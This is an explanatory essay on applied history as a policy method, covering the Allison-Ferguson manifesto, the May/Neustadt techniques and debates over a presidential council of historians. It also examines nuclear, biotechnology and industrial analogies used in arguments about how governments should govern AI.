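# Applied history as a method for AI governance and policymaking

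## What applied history is and why its founders wanted a council of historians

Applied history is the study of past cases to inform a present choice. A finance minister who reads about the bank failures of the 1930s before deciding whether to rescue a bank is practising it. The current movement dates from 2016, when two Harvard professors, the political scientist Graham Allison and the historian Niall Ferguson, published a manifesto for it and asked the next US president to appoint a council of historians. Most of the work since then has concerned foreign policy. Researchers and officials now also draw on the history of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the industrial revolutions to argue how governments should handle artificial intelligence.

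### Definition and origins

Allison and Ferguson's *Applied History Manifesto* (2016), published by the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center, defines applied history as the explicit attempt "to illuminate current challenges and choices" by analysing precedents and analogues. A precedent is an earlier decision or event of the same kind as the one at hand. An analogue is a past case that resembles the present one in some respects, and an analogy is the comparison between them.

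Applied historians start from a present-day predicament and search the historical record for perspective, clues about what may happen next, and possible courses of action with their likely consequences. Most other historians start from a past event or era and try to explain what happened and why. An applied historian might study the origins of the war in 1914, for example, to judge whether the United States and China are now in the position Britain and Germany were in then. Allison and Ferguson tentatively compared applied history's relationship to mainstream history with medicine's relationship to biochemistry. They then partly withdrew the comparison, writing that doctors and biochemists respect each other, whereas officials and historians mostly feel contempt for each other.

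Benjamin Shambaugh, a political scientist and historian in Iowa, coined the term "applied history" in 1909, and a series of publications called *Applied History* followed from 1912 to 1930. He used the term broadly, to include research for legislators and the care of public archives. The work lost its funding in the Great Depression and revived only in the 1970s. By 2016 the term usually meant the training of archivists and museum curators. Allison and Ferguson set this meaning aside in the shorter version of their manifesto, which *The Atlantic* printed that September, and claimed two earlier Harvard teachers, the historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt, as their predecessors.

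May joined the government at 22 and wrote the first official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the Cold War, as his former student Andrew Erdmann recounted in *"Lessons" of the Past?* (2025), a public conversation about May's legacy at the Hoover Institution. In a 1962 essay, May argued that officials act on axioms as well as on calculation, and that these axioms are nearly always historical. His 1973 book, *"Lessons" of the Past*, argued that history influences the people who make foreign policy, that they use it badly, and that they could use it with more discernment. He and Neustadt taught a course for mid-career legislators, ambassadors and military officers, which led to their book *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books that November, their students knew surprisingly little history but constantly used analogies to support decisions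 they already thought right.

### How the method works

Neustadt and May expected a decision maker in a crisis to spend about as long on the exercise as on watching the television news, so they kept the steps short and fairly plain.

The official starts by making three lists: what is known, what is unclear, and what is presumed. Making these lists keeps a meeting focused on what the problem is before anyone proposes a quick response.

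The next step is to trace the history of the issue. Neustadt and May advised analysts to ask for the story rather than the problem, which they called the Goldberg Rule. Their example of what can go wrong is the Soviet brigade in Cuba. In the summer of 1979, a senator told President Carter of a rumour that Soviet combat troops were on the island. Satellite photographs confirmed it, and a crisis followed in Washington while the Senate was considering the SALT II arms treaty. Nobody asked when the troops had arrived. They had almost certainly been there since 1962, and the intelligence agencies had forgotten about them. A telephone call to one of Kennedy's former ministers might have prevented the crisis. Instead, it took months to establish the facts, and opponents of the treaty used the affair against it in the meantime. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up the treaty.

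Only then does the official turn to analogies, using what Allison and Ferguson call the May Method. The official writes the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper, then lists similarities in one column and differences in another. Anyone who cannot find three of each should consult a historian. When Allison used the method to compare Europe in 1914 with the rivalry between the United States and China, he found seven similarities and seven differences. He came to think that war in the next decade was more likely than he had supposed, though still unlikely.

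The Korean War shows why the column of differences is useful. In June 1950 President Truman believed that the communists were behaving as Hitler, Mussolini and the Japanese had in the 1930s, and he sent troops. Neustadt and May thought he was right to do so. But the mistake of the 1930s was failing to stop an aggressor and restore the border, so the analogy, even if sound, justified going only as far as the border. Truman ordered his armies into North Korea, and China entered the war.

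An official can also list three likenesses and three differences for a comparison he has picked to suit his conclusion. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent President Johnson a memorandum comparing the French war in Vietnam with the American one. He found hardly any likenesses and many differences. France, for instance, had fought to keep a colony, under an unstable government and with the public against the war. Bundy may not have realized it, but this result depended on the date he chose. He used the France of 1954, which was on the edge of defeat. Had he used the France of 1950 or 1951, before its heavy commitment and losses, or asked what American opinion might look like by 1968, his lists would have been quite different.

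*Thinking in Time* also describes two looser habits. "Placement" means using what a person lived through to guess how he sees things. For example, Ronald Reagan's admiration for Franklin Roosevelt makes sense given that Reagan was a young man in the Depression. Seeing "time as a stream" means treating a decision as one point in a sequence that began earlier and will continue. Neustadt and May's model is George Marshall, who as secretary of state in the late 1940s refused to send troops to save the Chinese Nationalists, partly because he had watched the American public tire of wars since 1898.

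Allison and Ferguson put more weight on "what if" questions. Anyone who says that one thing caused another is also saying what would have happened without it, so historians use counterfactuals even when they don't admit it. In their manifesto, they propose doing this openly and applying it to policy. One such question is whether Vladimir Putin would still have intervened in Ukraine if the European Union had not offered the country an association agreement. The answers can't be checked, but the questions make people state which cause they think mattered.

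Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat who taught with May and directed the 9/11 Commission, distinguishes between direct and indirect history at all these steps. Direct history covers the issue itself, including its people, its institutions and how it arose, while indirect history covers other cases that somebody thinks are similar. Zelikow told the Hoover Institution audience in 2025 that officials constantly use indirect history and neglect direct history, which takes more work but is usually worth more. His example was the 2020 pandemic. Americans had built their public health system around 1890 for outbreaks such as yellow fever and cholera, and had left the power to act with states and counties. The federal Centers for Disease Control had no executive authority over any of them. According to Zelikow, nobody running the government in 2020 really knew this, though they could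 have learned it from five minutes of institutional history.

Zelikow gave another example in April 2026, at a webinar that the Hoover Institution held with the Harvard project for the manifesto's tenth anniversary. At American suggestion, the American and Mexican governments were again going after the leaders of the drug cartels. They had done the same under President Felipe Calderón between 2006 and 2012, with results that Zelikow considered poor and even counterproductive, but very few of the Americans discussing the policy seemed to remember it. Officials have less history to draw on when they deal with a new technology. The agencies and laws that will govern it have a past, but the technology itself has hardly any, so the debate soon turns to other cases.

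For those other cases, Zelikow's rule is that analogies suggest "possibilities, not probabilities". Suppose that 63% of 300 past cases ended in a certain way. He argues that the figure will hold for the next 300 but can't reliably predict case 301, and that every policy problem is a case 301. This goes too far statistically, because if the cases really were alike, 63% would be the right probability for the next one. His stronger arguments are that such cases are seldom alike and that an official's job is to change the odds anyway. Ferguson evidently disagrees with Zelikow, since he has the analysts at Greenmantle, his advisory firm, attach a probability to every forecast.

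### The council

In the manifesto, Allison and Ferguson also complain of a "history deficit" among the people who make American foreign policy, who they say know too little about the past of other countries and not much more about that of the United States. They write that George W. Bush did not appear in 2003 to appreciate the difference between Sunni and Shia Muslims, or what would follow from removing a Sunni-led regime in a country with a Shia majority. Barack Obama said in an interview published in January 2014 that he didn't really need George Kennan, the diplomat-historian of the early Cold War, and within two months Russia had annexed Crimea.

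Allison and Ferguson argued in their *Atlantic* essay, *Why the President Needs a Council of Historians*, that inviting friendly historians to dinner would not fix this. They wanted the president to appoint a full-time chair and two other full-time members, with a small staff and a place in the Executive Office. They modeled the council on the Council of Economic Advisers, which has given presidents professional economic advice since shortly after the Second World War. Historians had made similar proposals to Carter and Reagan, without success.

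The Belfer Center manifesto lists seven kinds of assignment that a president might give such a council:

- Is this unprecedented, and if not, what is it most like? A first search for analogues to ISIS, the jihadist group then holding much of Iraq and Syria, produced 50 brutal and fanatical movements, the Bolsheviks among them.
- What would an earlier president have done? Obama reportedly thought about Kennedy and the Cuban missiles when he dealt with Iran's nuclear programme.
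- What does an anniversary, such as the centenary of the First World War, mean for the present?
- What is the history of the state, institution or issue at hand, and how do the people on the other side understand it?
- What if we had acted otherwise, for instance by enforcing the "red line" against Syria in 2013?
- Can the United States avoid decline, and other questions of grand strategy.
- Which unlikely upheavals might still come, such as the fall of the Saudi royal family?

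A speechwriter can handle the anniversaries, but the requested background of a state or an institution is direct history, which would have been the council's most valuable product if Zelikow is right.

Allison and Ferguson cite the financial crisis of 2008 as evidence that historical knowledge helps policymakers. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had studied the Great Depression as an academic. He saw the crisis as a new form of the banking panics of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and he was determined not to repeat the mistakes made after 1929. In a 2010 speech he drew three lessons from the Depression: prosperity depends on financial stability, policymakers must respond forcefully to a severe crisis, and an international crisis needs an international response. The Fed had acted on these lessons. It bought government bonds and mortgage-backed securities on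 a scale that stretched its legal powers, supported foreign central banks, and persuaded them to join in cutting interest rates. Two other economists, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, had assembled a database of 350 financial crises over eight centuries. When many expected a quick rebound, they warned that growth might stay weak for another five to seven years, and the recovery was indeed slow.

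This example is good evidence for the value of historical knowledge but weaker evidence for a council. Bernanke was the decision maker, had spent years studying the precedent that mattered most, and could judge where it stopped applying without a memorandum from a historian. Allison and Ferguson fairly call his presence "sheer good luck", but three advisers would not have given another decision maker the same expertise.

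### The critics and Allison's answer

Gene Healy of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, challenged the manifesto's example of Iraq. Ferguson had cheered on the invasion in 2003, and wrote that historians might give Bush much of the credit for a turning point in the Middle East. Allison had been more guarded but had not opposed it. The administration also had access to Bernard Lewis, a distinguished historian of the region who knew all about Sunnis and Shiites. He lectured Vice-President Cheney over dinner and wrote in favour of the war. Expert historical advice had therefore encouraged the error that the manifesto relies on most. The manifesto does not answer this objection, and it is hard to see a good reply.

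Other critics argued that presidents would choose historians who agreed with them. The American Conservative's *The 'Council of Historical Advisers' Is a Terrible Idea* predicted an "analogy hunt" in support of conclusions already reached. Allison and Ferguson offer the May Method as a safeguard, but Bundy's memorandum suggests that it may do little to restrain someone who has made up his mind. Reason's *The Executive Branch Doesn't Need a New Ornament* also rejected the idea, and saw "science envy" in the hope that historians could say what was likely to happen. CBS News' *Should Next President Have A Dream Team Of Historians?*, an Associated Press story, quoted a more sympathetic view from Tom Cole, a Republican congressman and former history professor. He supported a council but said it would be worth something only if the president wanted its advice.

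Historians also had doubts about advising policymakers. Morley (2016), in *Do We Really Want Historians as Policy Advisers?*, could see no difference between a professional's analogy and an amateur's except the status of the person drawing it, since both have to emphasize the similarities and explain away the differences. He recalled a 1990 seminar at which Margaret Thatcher consulted historians about German reunification. They offered context but were repeatedly asked whether "the Germans" could be trusted. Wilson (2016), in *The Uneasy Relationship Between Policy and History*, attributed part of the difficulty to how the two professions work, since officials must build a coalition before they act, while historians don't need their colleagues to agree with them.

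Adelman (2016), in *Who Needs Historians?*, called the council a sensible idea but worried about the discipline. He argued that if funding depends on relevance, history with no obvious use today will be neglected, though nobody knows which parts of it will be needed in the next crisis. American universities cut back on foreign languages and regional studies after the Cold War, before the wars in the Middle East and the rise of China made that expertise necessary. He also warned his fellow historians against overselling themselves.

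Allison answers these objections by comparing historians with other advisers. He told the Associated Press in 2016 that nobody has a crystal ball, so the question is whether historians can add value "compared to the competition". He repeated the argument at the Hoover Institution webinar ten years later, saying that a council of historians need only do as well as the Council of Economic Advisers, or a little better, and that the economists' forecasting record is not very good. This answers the critics who ask for prophecy, but not Healy's objection that historians could make a bad decision worse. It also depends on a comparison of track records that Allison did not supply.

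John Bew, a historian at King's College London, went into Downing Street in 2019 and worked for four prime ministers, so his doubts deserve more weight than most. He told the webinar that he had never been comfortable with the idea of a council of applied historians. His description of the work suggests why. An adviser gets his chance on an aeroplane, or in a whisper before one minister argues with another, and the people he advises are tired and already attached to some crude analogy or favourite author. He can then offer only a compromised version of what he knows. It is hard to picture a three-member council producing such advice on assignment.

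Whitehall does routinely use one piece of applied history, the Chilcot checklist, a laminated card of questions drawn from the official inquiry into the Iraq war. Officials show it to ministers before grave decisions. Bew thought the questions sensible, but he suspected that the memory of Iraq now inclines governments to do nothing, even when action would be better.

### The position in 2026

The White House still has no council of historians, but an academic network for applied history has grown. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Project Newsletter* (2025) counted more than 500 "leaders" of the movement at 50 institutions in October 2025, and its *Applied History Network Newsletter* (2026) counted more than 600 at 70 institutions the following June. The larger centres include Harvard, Hoover, Yale and King's College London. These figures measure interest among scholars and are little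 evidence of how much applied history is used. The field's meaning also remains unsettled. Almost six years after the manifesto, Bram De Ridder of KU Leuven observed that the debate about it had not really taken off.

People mostly enter applied history through fellowships. The Belfer Center's *Ernest May Fellowship in History and Policy* brings five to ten historians a year to Harvard for ten months, before or just after the doctorate, to finish a book or another substantial publication. It pays $46,000 to doctoral candidates and $56,000 to those who have the degree. Historians have preference, but scholars in other fields can apply if their projects have a strong historical focus. Allison counts about 60 fellows so far. King's College London runs a fellowship for undergraduates from any department, now in its fifth year. One economics student used it to study the Dutch tulip mania in the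 hope of understanding speculative bubbles better.

Contact with officials is rarer. *Applied Economic History as Practical Historicism* (Colvin, Dorman and colleagues, 2026) describes long-running work between historians and policy advisers in Whitehall through a forum called History & Policy. But Ferguson, who told the Hoover Institution webinar that applied history works well for his paying clients, conceded that governments do not yet use it. He blames the slow pace of academic life, because an official who learns that the Strait of Hormuz has closed needs advice that day.

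Bew thinks the supply of history to government falls short of demand. He said ministers want more history than they used to, but the Foreign Office has lost research analysts and language skills, and many academics want nothing to do with the dilemmas of the state. The government can also be slow to find its own records. When Bew was working on a new national security strategy in 2020 and 2021, he asked the Ministry of Defence for its review from the late 1990s, and it took about six weeks to find a copy in a basement.

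## The case for using past technologies to guide AI policy

The case for studying past technologies is that societies have governed new and dangerous ones before, and that only this record shows how such efforts turn out. Laboratory tests of an AI system's behavior can't show whether rival governments will keep an agreement or whether scientists will respect a pause. The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, urge policymakers to stop treating AI governance as an abstract problem and to use the "rich, empirical record" of earlier attempts. The philosopher Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, argues that it is very useful to study a transformative technology that has already been developed, because we know so little about how such technologies will develop.

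Graham Allison applied the method to AI with the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) called the lessons of the nuclear era, properly adapted, "the best guidance available" to leaders confronting AI. The main lesson they drew is that deadly rivals can find common interests. The United States and the Soviet Union would each have preferred to be the only nuclear power, but both preferred two nuclear powers to twenty, so they worked together to stop the weapons spreading. Kissinger and Allison therefore proposed that President Biden and President Xi meet privately to discuss the dangers of AI, advised by a group of American and Chinese scientists. In the longer run, they wanted an agency for AI comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

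They also used the historical record to rule out some proposals. In their view, Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's for abolishing AI and Gary Marcus's for a global controlling body all repeated nuclear-era ideas that had failed because leading states would not subordinate their sovereignty. An IAEA for AI need not fail for the same reason, since the IAEA let the great powers keep their nuclear weapons.

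In *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) wrote that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were more salient than the similarities, chiefly because governments invented and owned the bomb, while companies are building AI. He still advised officials to consult history. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine do today. Allison credits decades of deliberate policy for this, and he finds it encouraging that the people who began that work were as confused as those thinking about AI are now.

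### International control of the atom, 1944 to 1951

Scientists raised the problem of controlling the atomic bomb before it existed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on international control. He thought he had impressed Roosevelt. But the president mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a long study of the episode written with AI in mind.

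Others in government soon reached similar views. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. A year later Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, proposed an agreement under which the Soviet Union would not develop the bomb, and the West would share peaceful atomic energy and promise not to use its own weapons. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

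The most detailed American plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. They assumed that inspection alone would never be enough, so an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium from the mine onwards and run every dangerous plant. States could still build power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last stage. The consultants also counted on "denaturing" reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a weapon, but this turned out not to work.

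President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan at the UN. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The Baruch Plan kept the idea of an international authority but gave much of the mining and refining back to private industry. It also removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and provided for swift punishment of violators, possibly by atomic attack. Its first step was a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States would have given up very little.

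Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that every country destroy its atomic weapons within three months of a treaty. His proposal kept the veto and left each state to punish its own violators. Since only the United States had bombs, it alone would have disarmed. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, understood why the Soviets objected to Baruch's plan. He wrote that the Russians held only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game.

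In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating mostly for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog essay on superintelligent AI, concludes from this history that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

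### What researchers conclude from the nuclear record

Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that the proposals for international control of nuclear weapons got as far as they did. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world and officially offered to give it up, on conditions. They think radical ideas can become policy when a technology is spectacular and ordinary politics already seems to have failed, as it did after the Second World War. They also suggest that reformers look for officials who are about to leave office, since Secretary of War Henry Stimson came to support international control just before he retired.

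The support was shallow, though. Truman lost interest by the middle of 1946, and Baruch preferred no deal to a compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe do not believe that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it what to attack. They also warn that the episode is a single case that might have turned out differently after one large shock, so they advise readers to study how people made decisions and to put less weight on the outcome. This advice is sensible, but it means that the episode provides less evidence about whether international control can work than its fame suggests.

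The evidence on secrecy is stronger. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, controlled what other officials could learn and used this to win arguments. He usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed only four. Secrecy also left the American government badly informed about its own weapons. In January 1946, military planners assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven.

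Ord is more concerned that secrets will reach rivals. Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos. According to Hatz's (2025) summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ord argues that a laboratory can't count on having time to do its safety work just before it builds a very powerful AI system, because its ideas will leak and its competitors will be close behind. Secrecy can also reveal what it is meant to hide. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some colleagues and journals to withhold papers on nuclear fission, starting in 1939. Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had stopped, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

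By Hatz's account, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in 2025 that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They drew the lesson that no rival will think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. The advice seems right, but the Baruch Plan is imperfect evidence for it because, if Zaidi and Dafoe are correct about Stalin, he would have refused a fair plan as well.

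More recently, *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the 1963 test-ban talks, starting from a dispute over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit a site to check whether a tremor had been an earthquake or an underground nuclear test. The Soviet Union offered three visits and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it would accept, and how much spying it would accept in return, rather than by relying on a seismologist's calculation. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

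Daley applies this to a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance every AI training run above a certain amount of computation. Data centres would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with inventories of chips and ask for access when something looked wrong. He expects the old difficulty to return in a worse form, because better analysis of the records would catch more cheating but also reveal more about how each side builds its models, so each side would want to disclose less. He also concedes that the agreement depends on both countries valuing early warning, since a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have no reason to sign.

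### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge hearings

Recombinant DNA research is a more hopeful analogue. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genetic material from different organisms. The work needed only a laboratory bench, often in the middle of a city. Paul Berg of Stanford and a few colleagues worried that someone might make a dangerous bacterium resistant to antibiotics or put cancer genes into a harmless one. In 1974 they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks, and scientists complied.

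In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They recommended extending the pause and matching the containment of each experiment to its risk. The National Institutes of Health drew on these recommendations in its June 1976 rules, which bound only the research it funded.

People who cite Asilomar as a model for AI often end their account with the conference. Aidinoff and Kaiser also describe what happened afterward in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. On the evening the NIH announced its rules, Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a public hearing on the research and told the audience that "no one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake". The city set up a review board and threatened to ban the research altogether if the board couldn't agree on rules that the council would accept.

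The board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. Harvard and MIT researchers explained their experiments to people with no scientific training, and supporters of competing safety rules debated one another. The board eventually asked for more safeguards than the NIH did, including a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The council unanimously adopted an ordinance in February 1977, two years after Asilomar. Groups in Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other cities held similar debates, and none simply accepted the scientists' recommendations.

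Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by experts is not enough. Researchers may see a danger first, but they are bad at predicting what will happen to an invention once it leaves the laboratory, and they can't decide alone which risks their neighbours should bear. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, which Aidinoff and Kaiser attribute to the trust that the hearings built. The city already had Harvard and MIT, so the ordinance can hardly explain all of that growth, but it clearly didn't drive the industry away.

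*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version of Aidinoff and Kaiser's argument published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, traces the history of the polygraph, or lie detector. Scientists and judges largely kept it out of American courtrooms, but nobody exercised similar control elsewhere. By 1983, employers and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year, with little evidence that they worked. Aidinoff and Kaiser see facial recognition following the same pattern.

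In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, against his country's regulations and the stated views of his profession. Vermeer (2024) points out in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that other researchers had known about the work and not stopped it. Vermeer thinks the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, by contrast, held because the field was small and its members agreed on a narrow set of technical risks. AI researchers had no such agreement in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on large experiments, and even many of its signatories continued them.

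### Steam, electricity and slow adoption

Nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA both suggest that governments should worry about what a technology might do as soon as it works, but the industrial revolutions suggest a problem that develops more slowly. Steam power and electricity were general-purpose technologies, which are technologies that come to be used across the whole economy, and their largest effects arrived long after their invention. The first factory owners to replace steam engines with electric motors often kept the old shafts and belts, and gained little. Productivity rose sharply only after owners redesigned their factories around electricity, about forty years after Edison opened his first power station.

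Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, drew on this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI's effects on the economy would also take decades, because companies, professions and laws change slowly even when models improve quickly. On this view, governments have time to adapt and should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, rather than try to restrict the technology to a few actors.

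In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained more power from past industrial revolutions by spreading a general-purpose technology widely than by inventing it first. The United States overtook Britain partly because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. A government persuaded by Ding would spend more on ordinary engineering education and worry less about who has the best AI model at any given time.

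In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) pays more attention to the people who lose out, because industrial workers often lost their trades well before the benefits spread. He recommends retraining, wage insurance, competition policy and public computing infrastructure. He lists ten parallels between industrialisation and AI without testing any closely, but says he would doubt the comparison if AI systems materially improved their own training without human oversight, or if change overwhelmed labour markets and the law within months.

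The pace of AI in late 2026 makes the first of these harder to dismiss. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so it is risky for policy to assume that the models themselves will improve slowly. But rapid invention does not refute an argument about adoption, because hospitals and courts still have to change how they work before they can make full use of a better model. Adoption may still be faster than it was for electricity, which needed new wiring and new buildings, because people can use a new model on computers they already own. AI systems may also be able to do some of the reorganising themselves. The forty years that factories took to adopt electricity are therefore probably an upper limit rather than a forecast.

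### How the choice of analogue settles the advice

To avoid relying on a single analogue, Vermeer compared how governments handled nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and asked which features of each had made its form of governance work or fail. The US government, for example, paid for the early internet and then handed it to private operators in 1995, when few people saw it as a safety risk.

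He uses encryption as a cautionary example. American officials classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but determined foreign users got it anyway. American software companies lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security flaws that engineers were still finding decades later. The table lists which features of AI would favour each model.

| If AI turns out to be | Closest model | What governments would do |
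|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can track | Nuclear technology | Set up an international agency to monitor it and share the benefits |
| Of little danger to safety or national security | The internet | Fund research and leave most standards to engineers and companies |
| Very dangerous but cheap to build | Genetic engineering | Work through bodies that researchers trust to agree on guidelines |
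| Easy to copy and pass on as software | Encryption, as a warning | Avoid relying on export controls that set security against the economy |

The classification depends partly on how Vermeer defined the cases. For instance, he describes genetic engineering as having no military use because he treats biological weapons as a separate subject. Including them would have made genetic engineering look much more like nuclear technology.

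The choice of analogy also changes the advice. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that let anyone with suitable computers run it. Someone thinking of nuclear weapons will call this proliferation and try to prevent it, while someone thinking of the early internet will welcome it. The signatories of a 2023 statement organised by Mozilla also welcomed openness, arguing that it makes AI safer. The history of encryption suggests that a ban would fail and do damage, and Asilomar suggests waiting until researchers have agreed on the risks. In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral rejects the nuclear comparison as counter-productive and would prefer governments to copy a public scientific project.

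Vermeer's remedy is to establish the features of AI before choosing a historical model. This works for cost and hardware, which people can measure. It works less well for danger, which distinguishes the models in his table more than any other feature and is also what the people recommending these models disagree about. Someone who already thinks AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons will find that the nuclear model fits, and the history will then seem to confirm that belief.

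## The case that historical analogies mislead AI policy

Most objections to historical analogies in AI policy target the comparison with nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have likened AI to more than fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the nuclear comparison appears to have prevailed. Some critics say that people who use it get nuclear history wrong. Others say that these people overlook a decisive difference between AI and nuclear weapons, or that they want to rally or comfort an audience more than to learn from the comparison.

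### Getting the past wrong

Many people believe that Hiroshima and Nagasaki shocked governments into stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that AI lacks similar rules because it has had no similar disaster. Even *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), which rejects most of the nuclear analogy, describes nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of the two cities.

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna who wrote a history of the IAEA, calls this account too simple in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop the weapons from spreading, and governments took more than a decade after the war to set up an international nuclear authority. The record supports her. Hiroshima gave governments a reason to want the bomb as well as to fear it, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France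 and China all tested their first bombs between 1949 and 1964, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology and limit the spread of weapons. According to Röhrlich, he also wanted to legitimize nuclear development despite its risks, draw public attention away from the bomb, and shape the new world order. If she is right, governments would need their own reasons to want an AI agreement, and a disaster would not be enough to produce one and might not be necessary.

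Klyman and Piliero also write that hard lines separate the peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology, while AI has no such lines. Röhrlich answers that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where the line is, and that states drew it through political, legal and technical bargaining. In Iran, for example, the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. The lack of a clear line between safe and dangerous AI is therefore a weaker objection to the nuclear analogy than it seems. But nobody can measure how dangerous an AI model is as simply as inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium.

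### Overlooking the difference that matters

An analogy can also fail when the history is accurate. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear fission's most important political use is as a weapon. They add that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, as it did for engines. They allow that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might be an exception.

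Their strongest argument is about what governments can withhold. They describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, whose members supply nuclear material for power stations and deny it to countries that want bombs. This works only if those countries can't get the material elsewhere. Every bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of these chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China, Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make them, and better algorithms can reduce the number needed. The finished model is software, which companies usually want to sell as widely as possible.

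This is a good argument against any plan to permanently stop AI from spreading. It is weaker against a plan to monitor or delay the most expensive training runs, which still need very large numbers of chips. Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept that export controls can buy time.

The critics still use analogies. Their preferred models include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Klyman and Piliero recommend the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous naval manoeuvres but not the ships themselves, and the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

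In *Back to the future* (2025), a talk for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the political scientist Julia Morse argued that every body used as a model for AI governance reflects its own political opportunities and constraints, many of which fit AI badly. In aviation, for example, an airline needs permission to land abroad, so a country that ignores the safety standards can lose its routes. But an AI company can reach foreign customers over the internet without permission, unless their government blocks it.

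### The Manhattan Project as a slogan

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its 2024 report a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge, a laboratory that began as part of the original project. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes an Energy Department post that called AI the next Manhattan Project and added that "THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN".

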